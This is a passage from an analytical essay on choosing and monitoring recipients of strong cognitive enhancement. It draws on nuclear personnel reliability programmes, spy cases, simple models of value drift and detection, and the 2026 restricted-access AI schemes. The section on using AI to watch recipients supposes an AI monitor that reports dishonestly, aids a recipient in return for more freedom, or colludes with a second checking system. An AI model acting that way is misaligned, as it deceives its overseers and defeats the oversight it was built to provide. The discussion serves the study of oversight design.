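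The gatekeeper could ask a candidate about her beliefs directly. If she were proud of them, she might explain everything she planned to do, which would make her easier to identify than a skilled manipulator. But she might also think it right to lie for her cause. And a gatekeeper who rejects people for their beliefs could easily reject anyone who disagrees with him. Many slave-owners would have seen an abolitionist as a dangerous fanatic. It would be safer to ask what the candidate would do if most people heard her arguments and still rejected her plan, and then check whether she has accepted that kind of defeat before.

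## Monitoring recipients over the years

Even well-chosen recipients need continued checks, because their values may worsen over the years. Governments already monitor people who handle nuclear weapons or state secrets over time. The governments' experience gives a rough idea of what monitoring can achieve when the watchers are about as intelligent as the people they watch.

### How governments check people they already trust

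People who work with nuclear weapons for the US military must belong to the Personnel Reliability Program. The Department of Defense's manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), requires a certifying official to interview each candidate, read their personnel file and decide whether they are reliable. Medical staff review the candidate's health records. The official must then observe each member's behaviour frequently for as long as they stay in the job. Members must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability, and investigators repeat the background check every five years. An official who has doubts can suspend someone for three months at a time, up to a year, but needs a reviewing official's approval to remove them altogether.

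The Department of Energy has a similar Human Reliability Program for people with access to nuclear explosives or the most sensitive nuclear material. Its rules, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Human Reliability Program* (2004), require everyone to requalify every twelve months. A supervisor reviews the person's conduct, a doctor examines them, a psychologist interviews them and a security specialist rereads their file. Everyone takes at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test a year, and must report within two hours of being called. Every third year they also take a psychological test. Anyone off sick for five days in a row must see a doctor or psychologist before returning to work.

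A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone has become unreliable must immediately stop them from working and keep them away from the material. The removal alone does not reduce the person's pay, which should make people more willing to report their own problems.

The Energy Department's rules define reliability as the ability to follow security and safety rules. Most of the warning signs that supervisors look for suggest illness, stress or disorder, such as heavy drinking, repeated money trouble and sudden changes of mood. Deceit is also on the list, but a supervisor has to notice it. The programme is therefore much better suited to catching a guard who has started to drink than one who secretly works for someone else and has no drinking or money problems.

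Many other Americans hold security clearances without belonging to either programme. The government used to reinvestigate them only every few years. It now relies increasingly on continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, financial and other records and alert officials to new entries. Officials can learn of an arrest or a bankruptcy soon after it happens, but a person's values may change without anything appearing in a database.

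According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by Congress's auditors, 10,603 people belonged to the military's Personnel Reliability Program at the end of 2016. Another 36,464 belonged to a separate Air Force programme for security forces. The services report to the Pentagon every year so that it can look for trends in removals. But the number of removals is a poor measure of how well a programme works, because nobody knows how many people it has missed.

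Monitoring can also focus too much on paperwork. Two 2014 reviews described by GAO found that frequent and intrusive inspections had left nuclear units more concerned with the inspections than with the reliability of their people. The units had already identified many of the problems in self-assessments, but senior leaders did not know the results. Inspectors now spend less time on records and more on asking staff how they would handle realistic cases.

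Removing someone from a programme achieves little if their pass still works. *Implementation and Administration of the Human Reliability Program*, a Department of Energy inspector general's audit of the Savannah River nuclear site, recommended a comprehensive review of whether one area had gaps in its access controls.

A programme for monitoring enhanced people would also have to last as long as they live. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set expiry dates for many of the department's regulations. The regulations governing the Human Reliability Program would have lapsed after five years unless the department extended them. The department withdrew the rule in July after objections, but a companion proposal with the same aim remains, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). Expiry dates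 make a government reconsider rules that may no longer be useful, but they would also let a recipient with bad values wait until monitoring was due to end before acting on them.

### What people knew about Bruce Ivins

Monitoring can fail even when somebody has the necessary information. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist, joined the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, in 1980 and worked on an anthrax vaccine. In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Ivins, acting alone, had sent them. CBS News reports that he died of an apparently deliberate overdose in 2008 after learning that prosecutors planned to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council committee later found the scientific evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusion but "not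 as definitive as stated", according to the Associated Press (2011).

Even if Ivins was innocent, his employer had good reason to keep him away from anthrax. In 2009 a federal judge authorised the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel to study his sealed psychiatric records. CBS News reports that the records went back to 1978, two years before the Army hired him. In its 2011 report, the panel concluded that his long history of mental problems should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance or working with dangerous pathogens. According to Lawfare, the panel also found that only his involuntary psychiatric commitment had prevented a mass shooting.

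Different people knew different parts of this history. Ivins had told mental health professionals that he had committed break-ins. They did not know how high his clearance was, and the panel thought they would have advised against it if they had known. Some people saw him behave strangely and put it down to eccentricity. Good Morning America quotes the panel's finding that the disqualifying information was "readily available" in his medical records. The Army could have obtained those records, but nobody there pursued the information.

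Ivins was also good at keeping the parts of his life separate. Ronald Schouten, a psychiatrist on the panel, said its members had been very impressed by Ivins's capacity to "wall-off" (The Washington Times, 2011). The panel made 14 recommendations, including that people should have to consent to the release of their medical records before they can get a clearance, and that background investigators should learn to recognise warning signs.

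The panel had the advantage of knowing whom to investigate and what he was supposed to have done. Most people with psychiatric histories never attack anyone, and no member of the panel believes there is a bioterrorist profile, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). An employer who removed everyone with a troubling medical record would lose many harmless people and discourage others from seeing a therapist. The military's nuclear programme avoids this problem in one situation. If a member has confidentially reported a sexual assault and it is affecting their work, a medical adviser can have them suspended without telling the certifying official about the assault.

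Ivins told therapists about his troubles. A stable recipient who told nobody her plans would leave investigators much less to find. Ana Montes, an American who spied for Cuba, was more like this. She was already working for Cuban intelligence when she joined the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she became its leading analyst on Cuba. She memorised secrets at work and typed them up at home. She spied because she objected to US policy in Latin America, and she took almost no money for it, so she had no unexplained wealth. A colleague reported his suspicions in 1996, but an investigator interviewed her and did not pursue the matter. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, after 16 years in which her employer had considered her an excellent analyst.

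### How a well-chosen group changes

A simple model, again with invented numbers, shows what happens when some recipients change for the worse and the gatekeeper catches only some of them. Suppose that each year a share d of the good recipients turn bad, and the gatekeeper catches and removes a share h of the bad ones. If there are G good recipients and B bad ones this year, next year there will be

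(1 − d)G good ones and (1 − h)B + dG bad ones.

The proportion of bad recipients settles down once both groups are shrinking at the same rate, which means that

(1 − h) + dG/B = 1 − d.

Rearranging this gives the bad share among those who remain:

B / (B + G) = d / h.

The number of bad recipients at the start does not appear in the result. If 0.2 per cent of good recipients turn bad each year and the gatekeeper catches 5 per cent of the bad ones, the bad share tends to 0.2/5, or 4 per cent, however well or badly the gatekeeper chose. (If h is smaller than d, the bad share keeps rising towards 100 per cent.)

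| Bad share at the start | After 10 years | After 20 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 6.3% | 4.9% |

Screening makes a large difference for the first ten or twenty years. A gatekeeper who needs trustworthy people for a single decade should put most of the effort into choosing them. But strong enhancement might last a lifetime, and after 40 years a group that started with no bad members is not much better than one that started with a tenth bad. Selecting people once and never monitoring them is worse still, because about 8 per cent of the group that started with no bad members would be bad after 40 years, and the share would keep rising.

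Halving the rate of drift or doubling the rate of detection would reduce the long-run share of bad recipients from 4 per cent to 2. A gatekeeper might find it easier to reduce drift, for instance by making sure that recipients keep friends who are willing to contradict them. If the gatekeeper wrongly removed 1 per cent of good recipients each year, the long-run bad share would be 5 per cent rather than 4, because there would be fewer good people left.

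Replacing recipients regularly would help. If a tenth of them left each year, and the gatekeeper filled every vacancy from a pool in which 1 per cent were bad, the bad share would settle at about 2 per cent. Replacement would work for access to AI models, but a recipient with edited genes would keep her abilities after leaving her job, and might resent having to go.

Nobody knows the values of d and h for any real programme. In the model, a bad recipient lasts 20 years on average before anyone catches her, roughly comparable to the 16 years Montes lasted. But one case is not enough for an estimate, and other spies may have lasted longer and never been caught.

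### When the watched are cleverer than the watchers

In the model, every bad recipient has the same chance of being caught each year. A recipient who is far more intelligent than her overseers would probably be harder to catch. If the chance were 0.5 per cent a year instead of 5, the share of bad recipients would eventually settle near 40 per cent, although this would take centuries.

An investigator monitoring someone 50 IQ points above him might see everything that person does and still not understand it, whereas the investigator who interviewed Montes could have understood what she was doing if he had seen it. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* raises two further worries, that society might have too much confidence in enhanced people and that they might be especially good at persuading it to let them do something dangerous.

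An overseer has to notice that a recipient is planning something, work out what the plan would do, and keep to his own judgement when she argues with him. Suppose she advises a finance ministry and drafts new banking rules that, ten years later, will give a company run by her friends control of most of the country's payments. The overseer fails to detect the plan if he never learns about the company. He fails to understand it if he knows about the company and has read every page of the rules, but doesn't see what they will lead to. He fails to keep to his own judgement if he sees exactly what they will lead to, but lets her convince him that the country would be better off.

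More surveillance mainly helps monitors detect what recipients do, and may not help them understand the reasons for it. Similarly, most spectators at a chess game between two grandmasters can see every move but could not explain why White has just moved a rook.

Existing programmes have no good way to handle people whom their overseers cannot understand. The Energy Department's rules require officials to resolve any doubt about a person's eligibility against that person. This is reasonable for a guard, because an official can usually settle the doubt by investigating. But an overseer who cannot follow a recipient's reasoning will always have some doubt about her. Applying the rule strictly would mean removing every recipient, including the good ones. The overseer would probably relax it instead, which would also benefit bad recipients.

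There is some evidence that it is possible to be more persuasive than the best humans. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A more intelligent person might not be equally persuasive, because an AI system may have other advantages, such as how fast it can produce arguments. An overseer who expects manipulation may also be harder to persuade than a member of the public asked for a donation. But a recipient whose advantage comes from an AI model could use it to plan what to say to her overseer.

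The gatekeeper could have the recipient submit her work in writing, and people who had never met her would decide what to do with it. She could still be persuasive on paper, though, and they would find her work harder to understand if they could not question her about it.

### Checking results instead of reasoning

An overseer can sometimes check a result without following the reasoning behind it. Few people could work out in their heads which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can check that 83 × 97 is right. If a recipient designs a vaccine, doctors can test it in a trial without knowing how she thought of it.

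The banking rules are much harder to check, because their effects would take ten years to appear and economists would then disagree about what caused them. By then, it would also be hard to take the payments system back from her friends.

Even a good test covers only what somebody thought to test. A trial can show that a recipient's vaccine prevents a disease, but it won't reveal that every factory making the vaccine will need an ingredient only she can supply. To be sure his tests cover everything important, the overseer would have to think of everything she has thought of. He could ask someone equally clever to design the tests, but then he would need a way to check that person.

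Spot checks are unlikely to catch someone who is honest most of the time. Suppose a recipient produces 100 pieces of work in a year and sabotages one of them. An overseer who examines ten at random has a 10 per cent chance of picking the sabotaged one. If he has an even chance of recognising the sabotage when he sees it, he has a 5 per cent chance of catching her, the same as h in the model. To double that chance, he would have to examine twice as much work or become twice as likely to recognise the sabotage.

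### Setting recipients against each other

Both nuclear programmes already rely on colleagues to report one another. A gatekeeper could go further and reward one recipient for finding faults in another's work. The gatekeeper would then have an enhanced person helping with the checking, and would only have to decide which recipient had the better case.

Courts do something similar when each side calls its own expert witness. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with judges who had to answer difficult questions about a text they had not read. The judges chose correctly 84 per cent of the time when two people who had read the text argued for opposite answers, and 74 per cent of the time when they heard from only one such person, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

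Hearing both sides helped, though the judges still got about one question in six wrong. The experts had the advantage of having read the text, and they could support a point by quoting from it. An overseer might do worse when one recipient claims that the banking rules are dangerous and another denies it. Neither can settle the matter with a quotation, so the overseer might believe the better speaker.

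The recipients might also prefer not to expose each other. Suppose two of them can each gain £1 million a year by keeping quiet about the other's abuses, and there is always a 90 per cent chance that the arrangement will last another year. Silence is then worth an expected £10 million to each, so a £5 million reward for exposing the other would not be enough. The more intelligent students in the experiments by Proto and colleagues learned to cooperate in much the same situation. Unlike the students' cooperation, the recipients' would harm the public.

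Those students cooperated much less when the chance of another round was only 50 per cent. If the gatekeeper changed the pairs often enough to have the same effect, silence would be worth £2 million and the £5 million reward would work. This would be difficult with only a dozen recipients in the world, because they would all expect to deal with one another again.

The gatekeeper could instead choose recipients who dislike each other or work for rival countries. But they would still share some interests, such as reducing the gatekeeper's control over them. The gatekeeper also couldn't be sure that their interests conflicted without knowing what they really wanted, and if he knew that, he would have little need for them to watch each other.

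### Enhancing the overseers

If ordinary overseers cannot keep up with the recipients, the gatekeeper could enhance the overseers too. They would then be recipients themselves, and someone would have to monitor them.

The nuclear programmes have a mild version of this problem. In the military's programme, a reviewing official screens the certifying official but need not belong to the programme. In the Energy Department's, the psychologists who assess other people must report any criminal charges against them or treatment they receive for alcohol problems to a medical director, who can suspend them. Neither chain of supervision has to go on for ever, because the people at the top can understand what the people at the bottom are doing. A chain of enhanced overseers would have to end either with ordinary people who could not understand the overseers below them, or with enhanced people whom nobody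 watched.

Smaller steps might help. Ordinary people could watch overseers who were 10 IQ points above them, who could watch others 10 points higher, and so on up to recipients with an advantage of 50 points. Each watcher might then be able to follow most of what the next person was doing. But there would be five links in this chain. If each had a 95 per cent chance of working, and they failed independently, the chance that all five worked would be

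0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

The overseers near the top might also feel closer to the recipients they watched than to the people at the bottom. Both groups would have similar abilities, and perhaps the same interest in fewer restrictions on enhanced people. If the overseers agreed to protect the recipients, the ordinary people at the bottom would receive good reports every year, whether or not they were accurate.

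### Using AI to watch recipients

An AI system could read everything a recipient wrote for her work, compare it with her earlier writing and point out consequences that a human overseer had missed. The gatekeeper could use such a system before anyone had invented strong enhancement. If the recipient's advantage came from an AI model, he could also give the overseers the same model, or a better one, and let them see how she had used hers.

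He could test an AI system in ways he could not test a person. For example, he could show it a thousand invented cases of sabotage, count how many it caught and then restart it with no memory of the test. This would give him an estimate of h, but only for the kinds of sabotage his staff could invent, and a more intelligent recipient might think of others.

The gatekeeper would also need to know that the system was reporting honestly. If it had goals of its own, it might help a recipient who offered to give it more freedom. The gatekeeper could use a second AI system to check the first, but the second might also be dishonest, or the two might collude.

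Many advocates want enhanced people to work on making AI systems trustworthy, so recipients might design or test the systems meant to monitor them. A recipient with bad values could leave a weakness that only she knew how to exploit, and the system would still pass every test anyone else could devise. The gatekeeper could ban recipients from working on those systems, but he would then have to rely on ordinary researchers, who, in Yudkowsky and Soares's view, are not capable of the work.

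## Whether to enhance a trusted few, everyone or no one

No known method of screening or monitoring would reliably keep dangerous people out of a group of recipients. How much this matters depends partly on how many recipients there are and on whether anyone else can stop the dangerous ones. A government that controlled a method of strong enhancement could give it to a small group it trusted, let everyone have it, withhold it until it knew how to make people morally better, or forbid it for now.

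### A small trusted group

The case for a small group is largely practical. An agency with 100 candidates can spend months on each one, speak to everybody they have worked with and keep monitoring them afterwards. With a million candidates, it could do little more than search databases.

Some urgent work may also need only a few people. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that AI alignment gains most from a few extremely intelligent people, because a researcher has to understand most of the known obstacles before she can usefully choose what to work on. Research that makes AI more powerful, by contrast, also gains from many people who are only somewhat more intelligent. Anyone who accepts this and fears superintelligence has a reason to prefer a hundred greatly enhanced people to a million slightly enhanced ones, although Benson-Tilsen does not draw that conclusion.

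The oldest full design for such a group is in Book III of Plato's *Republic*. The rulers of his city come from a class of guardians. Plato thinks people can be argued out of a conviction, or forget it over time, without noticing. He thinks pain can also force them to give it up, and pleasure or fear can bewitch them into doing so. The city's founders therefore watch the guardians from childhood and expose them to all of these. They set them hard labour and contests, frighten them, and then tempt them with pleasures. Only those who keep their concern for the city through childhood, youth and adulthood become rulers.

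Plato restricts how his guardians live because he does not trust the tests alone. They own nothing beyond necessities and live in houses that anyone may enter. They eat together, and the other citizens give them just enough to last the year. They may not even touch gold or silver. He thinks that if they owned land and money, they would become the citizens' masters instead of their protectors.

The tests last for decades, and the rules about property protect the city even when the tests have failed. Both are good ideas, but they would work less well on enhanced people. A ban on property removes only one motive for abusing power, and a recipient convinced that she knows best might not care about money. Keeping guardians' homes open lets citizens see whether a guardian is hoarding gold, but not what she is planning. Plato did not expect his city to last. In Book VIII the rulers misjudge who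 should have children with whom, and less suitable people become guardians. The guardians eventually divide the land among themselves and enslave the citizens they used to protect.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that reserving strong enhancement for morally good people is largely infeasible and ethically fraught. He sees a strong moral reason for an inventor to share a new method, though he doesn't claim that the inventor must share it with everyone at once. He also sees a separate political reason, which is that withholding the method, even if it were right, would give other people good grounds for conflict. In many situations, this would leave little room for choosing recipients.

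These reasons are strongest for enhancing embryos. Many parents want to use the same technique to prevent disease, so a government could not easily reserve it for a few people. The reasons are weaker for an AI model, which a company can keep on its own computers.

### Choosing by lot

Inviting applications will attract the people who most want to be cleverer than everyone else, including some who want it for bad reasons. Choosing recipients by lot from the whole population would avoid this self-selection.

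The following numbers are invented. Suppose one adult in 10,000 is dangerous, meaning that with strong enhancement they would try to do something catastrophic. Suppose also that 1 per cent of ordinary people would apply for enhancement, and 10 per cent of dangerous people. About one applicant in 1,000 would then be dangerous. If the gatekeeper picked 100 applicants at random, the chance of including at least one dangerous person would be

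1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10 per cent.

If the gatekeeper drew the 100 from all adults instead, the chance would be

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 per cent.

People would have to be free to refuse, which would reduce this benefit. If half of the ordinary people refused and none of the dangerous ones did, the risk would rise to about 2 per cent.

A lottery also gives ambitious families no reason to coach their children, because nobody can improve their chances by pretending to be good. It stops the gatekeeper from favouring friends, provided that somebody checks the draw. *Luck, Genes, and Equality* (2007) considers a lottery for a different reason, as one of several rules an egalitarian society might use to share out genetic advantages.

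The main weakness of a lottery is that it ignores skill. Most of the 100 winners would not want to do alignment research, and raising an average person to genius level would not make them more capable than the best researchers alive. The gatekeeper could instead draw lots among mathematicians. Some of them would be ambitious, but they would at least have chosen their career before anyone offered enhancement.

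Classical Athens filled most of its public offices by lot, but it elected its generals because it wanted skilled ones. It examined the people chosen by lot before they took office, limited most of them to a one-year term and audited them afterwards. An enhancement lottery could copy the examination and the audit, but it could copy the one-year term only if the gatekeeper could take the enhancement back.

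### Access for everyone

The main safety argument for general access is that good people vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, points out that large moral majorities usually restrain people who deviate from their standards. A deviating minority might capture a powerful technology that only a few people have, or those few might begin to deviate themselves. General access would also make the majority better at enforcing its standards.

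The other argument is about justice. In *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2009) warn that a powerful innovation can lead to domination or exclusion if it spreads too slowly. They imagine a society where most people have enhancements that let them work together in new and very productive ways. People without the enhancements might be unable to take part, much as a wheelchair user cannot enter a courthouse that has only steps. Even if they lived comfortably, society would in effect have disabled them.

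Buchanan and colleagues propose a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation to speed up the spread of important inventions. If a company's high prices were keeping an invention from people who needed it, the institute would first warn the company privately and then publicly. As a last resort, it could authorise governments to let other firms make the product, for perhaps one to ten years and only in the countries affected. The company would receive a fair price, though less than it could earn as a monopoly. An assembly of perhaps 32 members would decide, with equal numbers from rich countries, developing countries, charities and innovative firms. To act at once, the institute would need a large majority overall and a majority in three of the four groups, so no group could block a decision alone.

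This could make an expensive treatment much cheaper. It would help less if few doctors could perform the treatment, and a patent licence would not give anyone a copy of a company's AI model. The warnings are also slow by design. The delay would matter little for embryos, which take twenty years to grow up, but a company or government with sole use of a very capable model might gain a decisive lead before the assembly met.

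In his 2011 book *Beyond Humanity?*, Buchanan also argues that many enhancements would become more useful as more people had them. His model is literacy, because reading is worth more when others can write, and states taught it to nearly everyone through schools. Spiekermann (2011), in a review of the book, replies that nobody knows which enhancements would work like this. Where people compete, the benefit may depend on having more ability than others. And if a drug helped most when everyone took it, people who refused it for fear of side effects would be at a serious disadvantage.

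There may also never be a time when everyone is equal. *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow, 2015) calls the likely result an "enhanced rat race", in which each group of enhanced people risks losing out to the next, whose enhancements are better. This would also weaken the safety argument, because a million people with the genetic enhancements of 2050 might not be able to restrain someone with those of 2070, and they could not replace their own genes to catch up.

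General access would also begin with a small group. Money and willingness to take risks would decide who was in it, and nobody would have checked their character. Benson-Tilsen suspects that early users might be unusually reckless or sure of themselves, and that some parents might enhance their children to serve a cause. If the first recipients formed the close community he worries about, and benefited from being a small group, they would share an interest in delaying access for everyone else and would be better than anyone else at arguing for delay. The first cohort might be the only enhanced people for weeks or months with AI models, but possibly for years with embryos, so it is important to let different kinds of people in early.

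### Moral improvement first

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that making people more intelligent is dangerous unless they also become morally better. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* traces a similar worry to José Delgado, an early researcher on brain stimulation, who wanted biomedical treatments as well as education to reduce violence. Persson and Savulescu's argument, as Harris (2010) sets it out in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, runs as follows:

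1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, makes it increasingly possible for small groups or single people to harm millions, for example with biological weapons.
3. In a population as large as the world's, some people are bound to want to do this, unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Moral enhancement on the scale required is not possible now and is unlikely to be possible soon.
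5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes it more so, until someone finds effective moral enhancement and people use it.

Harris took this as advice to put cognitive enhancement on hold, and objected that people would die whom faster science could have saved. Persson and Savulescu's paper had concluded that there was a reason not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future. But in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they deny that they want to wait. They think the world urgently needs moral enhancement, and that cognitive enhancement might help scientists to find it in time. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argue that a delay would threaten the development of moral enhancement. Anyone who wants to delay cognitive enhancement therefore needs to explain how moral enhancement will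 be developed without it.

The first premise is the most disputed. Harris points to a passenger who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board, and probably saved them all within minutes. Persson and Savulescu reply that such chances are rare. Most drivers could kill several people any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. They compare a human life to a house of cards, which stands only if nearly all the cards stay in place, so removing one can bring it down.

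They are right about how often ordinary people get the chance to help and to harm. What this implies for enhancement is less clear. Benson-Tilsen agrees that hurting is easier than helping, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He expects extra intelligence to help people do good more than it helps them do harm, because anyone with a knife can injure a patient, while operating successfully takes a great deal of knowledge. This is plausible for stabbings, which need no new ideas, but much less plausible for an engineered disease, because lack of skill may be all that stops some people from making one.

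Harris also thinks moral enhancement threatens freedom. He quotes God's line in *Paradise Lost* that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that there is no virtue in doing what one must. Persson and Savulescu reply that if people can be free even when causes fully determine their choices, a treatment that makes them choose well more often leaves them as free as someone who is naturally good. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines people's choices, they argue, no treatment can completely control what free people choose.

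This is a reasonable answer about the person's own will, but it leaves out whoever gives the treatment. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that would predict people's decisions and prevent only the atrocious ones. They think it would leave people extensive freedom. In *Better living through chemistry*, Sparrow objects that such a machine could make people unfree even if it intervened only when they chose to act immorally, because someone would hold power over them. He also thinks technology for shaping people's dispositions is much more likely to be used badly than well.

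The objection that moral enhancement restricts freedom is weaker when it is only a condition of receiving cognitive enhancement. Adults who dislike the condition can decline both, but embryos cannot refuse, and their parents or the state would decide for them what counted as good character.

Requiring moral enhancement only for people who receive cognitive enhancement would also be easier than Persson and Savulescu's original aim of morally improving all of humanity. It would have a large advantage over a test, because someone with bad values may pass a test by imitating a good person, but a treatment that worked would change those values.

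Nobody has such a treatment. In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) expected that people would probably be able to improve their motives in the medium-term future. Three years later, Persson and Savulescu admitted that finding and applying the techniques might take too long. One of their examples, hormonal treatment that lowers the sex drive of paedophiles, reduces a dangerous desire, which is far less than making someone fair or concerned for others. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* discusses a more recent candidate, but also reports the objection that people disagree about what moral improvement is.

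Researchers would also need to show that a treatment worked, and the first candidates for strong enhancement would have good reason to pretend it had.

A moral treatment would not deal with mistakes either. Harris stresses that incompetence can cause a disaster as easily as malice can, and he expects cognitive enhancement to reduce incompetence. Persson and Savulescu accept that incompetence is also dangerous, and say only that moral enhancement is necessary, not sufficient.

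People with ordinary moral failings would have to design any moral enhancement programme. After Persson and Savulescu expanded their case into a book, *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014) argued that rules written before people had improved would reflect the faults the programme was meant to cure. This does not always hold, since flawed people have written good laws against their own faults. But it is a serious problem if the first treatment is permanent, because its designers could not correct it after becoming wiser. There may also be few volunteers. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* cites the view that the public is unlikely to want engineered virtue, whereas many people want to be cleverer.

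### No one for now

The strongest argument for a moratorium is that a government can lift it later but cannot undo genetic edits. Waiting would give researchers time to improve screening and societies time to decide what they want.

Opponents of genetic enhancement also appeal to equality. Marcy Darnovsky explains in *All in the Genes* (2008), an exchange with the law professor Hank Greely, that her organisation, the Center for Genetics and Society, opposes heritable enhancement because children with expensive advantages would probably deepen inequality and suffer or cause new forms of discrimination. Hasson and Darnovsky report in *Genetic Justice* (2020) that international policy and human rights documents have mostly held that heritable genetic modification should be illegal. A moratorium on strong enhancement could build on this position, but it would also have to cover implants, embryo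 selection and perhaps AI models.

It would be hard to get everyone to comply with a decision to enhance no one. Buchanan and colleagues expect voluntary restraint to fail, because each country would gain by going ahead while the others held back, and even a country willing to wait could not be sure that the rest would. They think legal bans would work little better. When some countries restricted gene therapy and research on human embryonic stem cells, the work moved to places with looser rules. Many governments would also be unable to enforce a worldwide ban.

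Rich individuals could defect too. One participant in the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2* guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might be enough to develop strong genetic enhancement within five or ten years. Another suggested that a small, scientifically advanced country might tolerate the work in return for the investment. If these guesses are roughly right, a single billionaire could pay for the work.

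A ban would also change who received the enhancement, because people who obey laws would go without. Suppose a million people would have been enhanced under general access, 100 of them dangerous. In the worst case, all 100 would get round the ban, along with 9,900 others. The ban would then have prevented 99 per cent of enhancements but stopped none of the dangerous people, leaving far fewer enhanced people to oppose them. If the ban stopped dangerous people as often as everyone else, only one of them would get through. The actual number would probably be somewhere between 1 and 100, so a ban could be worth having even if some people got round it.

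How easily people could evade a ban would depend on the method of enhancement. Benson-Tilsen notes that AI projects which rely on very large training runs are easier to regulate than research by a few people with ordinary computers, because data centres need a lot of power and many chips. A fertility laboratory would be easier to hide than a data centre. But enhanced embryos take so long to grow into adults that other countries might learn of a secret programme long before they could cause harm.

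According to a review of *Beyond Humanity?* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Buchanan treats enhancement as more or less inevitable and prefers to ask how a liberal democracy should manage it. The reviewer agrees that research will continue, but thinks it still helps to ask whether to use enhancement, because the questioning makes progress slower and more careful. He adds that enhanced people in one society would affect every other society, including those that are not liberal or democratic. This makes a moratorium more desirable, although a moratorium in only one country would be less useful.

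### What a million peers could prevent

The choice between a small group and general access depends on whether good recipients could stop dangerous ones. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is dangerous, as assumed earlier, and that each dangerous recipient attempts one catastrophe. A group of 100 recipients would have about a 1 per cent chance of including a dangerous person. A group of a million would include about 100 dangerous people, but they would face about 999,900 others with similar abilities.

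With a million recipients, the expected number of attempts is 10,000 times higher. General access is therefore as safe as a small group with no defences only if peers stop all but about one attempt in 10,000. That is a very demanding standard. If they stopped 99 attempts in every 100, the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeded would still be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

Large numbers of peers might still meet the standard. Suppose good recipients divide the watching evenly, so that 9,999 of them watch each dangerous person in the large group and 99 in the small one. Suppose also that each watcher independently has the same small chance of discovering and stopping an attempt.

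| Chance that a given watcher stops an attempt | Risk of catastrophe, 100 recipients | Risk of catastrophe, 1,000,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | Certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.4% | Almost none |

The two policies are equally safe when the chance is about 1 in 1,100. Nobody could estimate that chance well enough to know which policy is safer.

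The result also depends on the watchers failing independently, but people with the same enhancement and education could easily share a blind spot. If one attempt in 100 were of a kind that no peer could stop, adding watchers would not prevent it, and the risk with a million recipients would again be at least 63 per cent.

A dangerous person's goal may matter more than the number of people watching. General access is a good defence against someone who wants to rule a country, because she has to defeat her rivals and keep them defeated for years, which gives them many chances to respond. If she is one of only a hundred enhanced people and the others take her side, nobody may be able to resist her, but if a million others have her abilities, she has no special advantage over them.

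It is a much poorer defence against someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, because she needs to succeed only once. Persson and Savulescu compare eradicating smallpox with spreading it. The World Health Organization's eradication campaign took from 1967 to 1977 and had to reach every country, whereas a group that released a modified virus in major airports could start a global epidemic much faster. Harris replies that cognitively enhanced scientists might develop a vaccine in time. That might happen if they had warning or had already prepared a defence. A million enhanced people could design better vaccines than a hundred, but they would still have to make the vaccines and deliver them to billions of people while the disease spread.

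A small group looks safer against this kind of attack only if its members are no more dangerous than average. If ambition or poor screening raised the share of dangerous people to one in 100, a group of 100 would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. Members' values can also worsen later. If the share of bad recipients rose to the 4 per cent in the earlier model of monitoring, a group of 100 would include about four, and only about 96 people of equal ability could oppose them.

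## Restricted access to powerful AI models in 2026

In 2026 AI companies and the US government had to decide who would be first to get access to new AI models that could find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. According to their makers, the models did this better than all but the most skilled human experts. These access schemes are the nearest existing case to choosing who should receive strong cognitive enhancement, although the models did not change anyone's brain and the gatekeepers were mostly trying to keep out hackers and foreign users, not to select people of good character.

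### A head start for defenders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. Such a model can help a company find and repair flaws in its software, or help a criminal find and exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes a programme to give defenders the model first. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software that much of the internet runs on.

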